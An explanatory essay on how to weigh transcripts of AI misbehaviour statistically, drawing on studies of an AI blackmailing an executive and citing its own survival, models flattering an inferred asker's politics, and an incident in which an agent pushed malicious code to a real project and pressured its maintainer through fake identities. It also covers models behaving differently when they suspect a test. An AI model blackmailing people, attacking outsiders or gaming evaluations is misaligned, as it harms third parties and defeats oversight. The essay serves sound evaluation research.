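If an agent deletes a user's files without permission in the only run anyone has made, the observed rate is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from 2.5% to 100%. An agent with a true rate of 2.5% would still do this in one run out of 40, so the run excludes only lower rates. It is therefore nearly useless for measuring how often the agent deletes files, which supports the sceptics.

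The same run does better at choosing between two specific rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{deletion} \mid p = 0.5)}{P(\text{deletion} \mid p = 0.01)} = \frac{0.5}{0.01} = 50$$

The deletion is 50 times as likely if the model's rate is 50% as it is if the rate is 1%. A reader who had thought the 1% rate ten times as likely as the 50% rate should now think the 50% rate five times as likely. One run can therefore overturn a fairly firm opinion. But the same run hardly helps the reader choose between 50% and 100%, because the deletion is only twice as likely at 100%.

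### How somebody found the transcript

The ratio of 50 to 1 applies if somebody made one run and would have reported it whatever happened. If somebody searched 1,000 runs for the most striking one, the chance of finding at least one deletion, $1-(1-p)^{1000}$, is 99.996% at a rate of 1% and practically 100% at a rate of 50%. Such a transcript would almost certainly be found in either case, so it no longer favours one rate over the other, and the reader who beforehand thought the 1% rate ten times as likely should still think so.

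A transcript selected in this way is still some evidence about the rate. If the true rate were one in a million, a search of 1,000 runs would find a case only 0.1% of the time, so finding one is about 1,000 times as likely if the rate is 1%. The other 999 runs are even more informative. If none of them contains a deletion, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with an interval from about 0.003% to 0.56%, which rules out a 50% rate.

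Real searches can be far larger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth among transcripts that this scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as severe.

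The rate of the behaviour is four divided by the number of runs in which a model could have reached a real system, which is much smaller than 481 million. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, which a model would have needed. All four cases came from tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

Researchers also create alarming transcripts on purpose. Anthropic describes one collection, from the summer of 2026, as what its researchers find when they "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment" in simulations. Such cases show what models can do, but the number of cases depends partly on how hard the researchers looked.

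### When nothing happens

A clean record is also easy to overrate. If a behaviour has a rate of $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate of roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent deletes no files in 100 runs, its deletion rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an agent working on 10,000 tasks a day would delete files in about 300 of them. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a deletion, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Repeated runs of the same few prompts provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different prompts.

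When a behaviour is rare, false detections can also outnumber real cases. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a deletion, and a program finds every deletion but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. About ten of every eleven flagged runs will then be false alarms, so someone has to read the flagged transcripts to count the real deletions.

### Stable answers that depend on who is asking

Even a precise rate for one prompt isn't yet a disposition, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of situations. If $p(x)$ is the rate in situation $x$, the average over a range of situations $S$ is

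$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}[\,p(x)\,]$$

If a model always deletes files in one of 100 situations and never in the other 99, its average deletion rate across them is 1%. But anyone who repeated a single prompt would measure either 0% or 100%.

Political questionnaires provide a measured example. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three standard questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no information about the asker, all six leaned left. The researchers then took 500 survey questions that strongly divide Americans by party and added one sentence about the asker:

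| What the prompt said about the asker | Questions on which a model answered more like Democrats than Republicans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% to 77% |
| A university researcher | Within 5 points of each model's first figure |
| A progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

Random variation doesn't explain these shifts. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the main comparisons three more times at temperature 1 and once with greedy decoding. In most cases a model chose the same option every time. Answers to the Republican asker varied most, but the typical variation between runs was about a fifth of the average shift. Under greedy decoding, every model's answers still shifted much more for the Republican than for the Democrat.

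A researcher could therefore have repeated the usual prompt a thousand times, obtained a precise estimate of about 75%, and wrongly concluded that the models had a fixed political position. More repeats would not have exposed the mistake, because finding it required trying other prompts.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models adapt to the person they infer is asking. When asked which option the asker wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time with the usual prompt and 19% of the time when the prompt included the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". But a model could read that sentence as a request to answer like a conservative Republican, and the researchers accept that this probably accounts for some of the shift.

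They also point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak support for their explanation, since there were only six models and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

Under either explanation, "leans left" is an incomplete description of these models, which mostly answer like Democrats unless the asker claims to be a conservative Republican. A conditional pattern like this can also be a disposition, and this one was stable across repeats and present in all six models.

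### Whether a stated reason caused the action

A reasoning model's transcript may also seem to show why the model acted as it did, because the model writes out its reasons first. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reasons affect what the model does. In its fictional scenario, a model manages a company's email and reads there that an executive is having an affair and plans to erase the model that afternoon.

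In some runs the model blackmails the executive, and its reasoning includes statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The obvious interpretation is that the model acted to save itself. If so, removing the idea of self-preservation from its reasoning should make blackmail less common.

Macar and colleagues took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Unlike the method in *Thought Anchors*, theirs resamples whenever a removed idea comes back, until it stays out of the rest of the reasoning. The number of attempts this takes is the idea's resilience. They then compare the decisions in runs with and without the idea.

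Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly changed what the models did. The KL divergence between decisions with and without these statements was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points between two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatened to expose the affair, had a larger effect.

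This is evidence against the obvious interpretation, but it doesn't refute it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation influences the models. A motive could affect the decision without appearing in the text, and deleting the sentence would then leave the motive in place.

Another of their experiments shows that a model's answer can be influenced by something its reply doesn't mention. The team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one reply that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

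They then copied the opening sentences of that reply into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish, repeating this with longer and longer openings. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part grew, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, so someone looking for a single dishonest sentence would probably not find one.

The team also compared two ways of changing a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced during resampling had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. So when an edit changes nothing, the reason may only be that the new text didn't fit the model's reasoning.

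### A real incident and its 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to interpret what agents did in one of its exercises. Their task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise comprised 122 runs by seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

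In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's security staff found the run in this transcript after noticing unusual network traffic, so it was not chosen at random. But AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, so we know how many runs the transcript came from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%.

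Even this interval is too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Counting actions would be even more misleading, because most of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI lists were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

The set-up clearly contributed to the behaviour, which Willison found "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. Some prompts also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with that error.

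But the set-up doesn't explain why the models differed so much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action in 1 of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. If every run had been equally likely to go wrong, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten bad runs would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The shared accounts weaken this calculation, but the large imbalance still suggests that the model mattered as well as the situation.

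AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and said it could not yet tell how likely it was in other settings. The original runs support no more than that, and they don't show why Mythos 5 behaved this way. It had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have had good grounds for this mistake, or it might have attacked them regardless of the evidence.

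### Replaying the decisive moment

In October AISI (2026) announced the results of an investigation into how far a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to act as intended and respect set limits, had contributed. The full report is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a transcript grows too long for the model to read in full, the software summarises it. The investigators took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and had the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated every tool response so that nothing reached the internet.

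The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. Each stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They tested nine versions, with between zero and 16 clarifications, 25 times each. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 86% to 100% for the continuation rate.

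Evidence that the target was real had made no measurable difference, but adding a section that told the model not to attack the maintainer stopped most of the attacks. The model continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, with an interval from about 3% to 31%.

Those three runs also show how misleading a selected transcript can be. Anyone who published one of them could truthfully report that Mythos 5 had attacked a real person after writing in its own notes that it shouldn't. Readers couldn't know from that transcript that it didn't attack in the other 22 runs.

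Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation instead of letting it continue. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked just as often. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Interviewing a model is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does during a task.

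The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. For example, in about 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person. Human programmers who use such assistants often keep the same kind of file, so its presence is about equally likely whether or not the maintainer is real. Mythos 5 also sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation.

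All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made the attack acceptable. As an attack continued, Mythos 5 also became more likely to write that the maintainer was not real. But when another model assessed what the agent had seen in 25 of these runs, it rated the new evidence as pointing against a link with the exercise in 18 runs and towards a link in only 1.

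Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks and so favoured convenient conclusions, though they had no access to the training data. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its own four incidents, where Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay from the middle of a run measures only part of the risk. The chance of an attack in a fresh run is

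$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{reach this point}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{reach this point})$$

If one run in 500 reaches a certain point and half of those go on to attack, the overall rate is 0.1%. Measuring that rate directly would take thousands of runs, while 100 replays from that point give a good estimate of how often the model goes on to attack. Estimating how often runs reach that point still requires complete runs.

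In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 had already acted against the maintainer before the point where the replays began, and the summary included its plans for the next steps. That it almost always continued shows how firmly it stuck to a course it had begun, but is little evidence of how often it would begin one. XenoSpectrum also notes that recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

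Another problem is that the researchers wrote the clarifications, which appeared alongside the model's own attack plan and partly contradicted it. In *Thought Branches*, handwritten additions had much weaker effects than a model's own sentences, so Mythos 5 might have responded more to evidence it had found itself. To test this, researchers could resample an earlier part of the run until the model wrote, unprompted, that the maintainer was real, and then let it continue.

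### New scenarios and newer models

Replays of one incident can't show whether the behaviour extends beyond it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested eight models on 100 new simulated security challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
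|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The 60% figure is much better evidence of a disposition than the original transcript because it covers many targets and situations. But it applies only to difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed, and the researchers don't extend it to other kinds of work.

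GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but they gave different reasons for not attacking. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. It also sometimes developed and tested attacks without delivering them, which Opus 5.5 never did.

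Even for Opus 5.5, the result is consistent with a rate of up to about 1% if all 300 runs were independent. If the three runs of each scenario always agreed, the 300 runs would amount to only 100 independent observations, and the limit would be about 3%.

Newer models may also have behaved better because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be testing its alignment, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they knew they were being evaluated. Running the same scenarios again wouldn't show which explanation is right, since both predict the same low rates. That would require scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests.

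GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may instead overstate how often it would attack a target it believed was real, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. The attacks were outside its instructions either way.

Rates from different sets of scenarios can differ widely. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a newer Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for the earlier Mythos model. AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%. Both figures can be right because the assessments counted different actions in different situations, but neither is very informative without a description of the test.

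### What to report with a transcript

A report based on one transcript should first state how the transcript was found. The same text carries very different weight depending on whether it came from a random check, a complaint, a security alert or a deliberate search. If it came from a search, readers also need to know how many runs the search covered and how many of those could have shown the behaviour.

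The report should also give the total number of runs and how many showed the behaviour, counting runs rather than separate actions. It should say how many different prompts the runs used and which parts of them the researchers varied. Those changes should include some that ought to affect the behaviour, such as an explicit prohibition, and some that ought not to, such as a reworded request. The report should also say how often the behaviour recurred in replays and the point from which the replays began.

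For the agent that deleted a user's files, a short report of this kind might read:

> A customer's complaint led us to this transcript. We searched 2,000 other runs in which the agent could delete files and found two more in which it did so without permission. We then ran the customer's prompt 50 times from the beginning, and the agent deleted files without permission in 4 runs. When we restarted the original run just before the deletion, it did so in 41 of 50 restarts. Rewording the request made no clear difference, but after we added an instruction to ask before deleting anything, the agent deleted files in 2 of 50 restarts.
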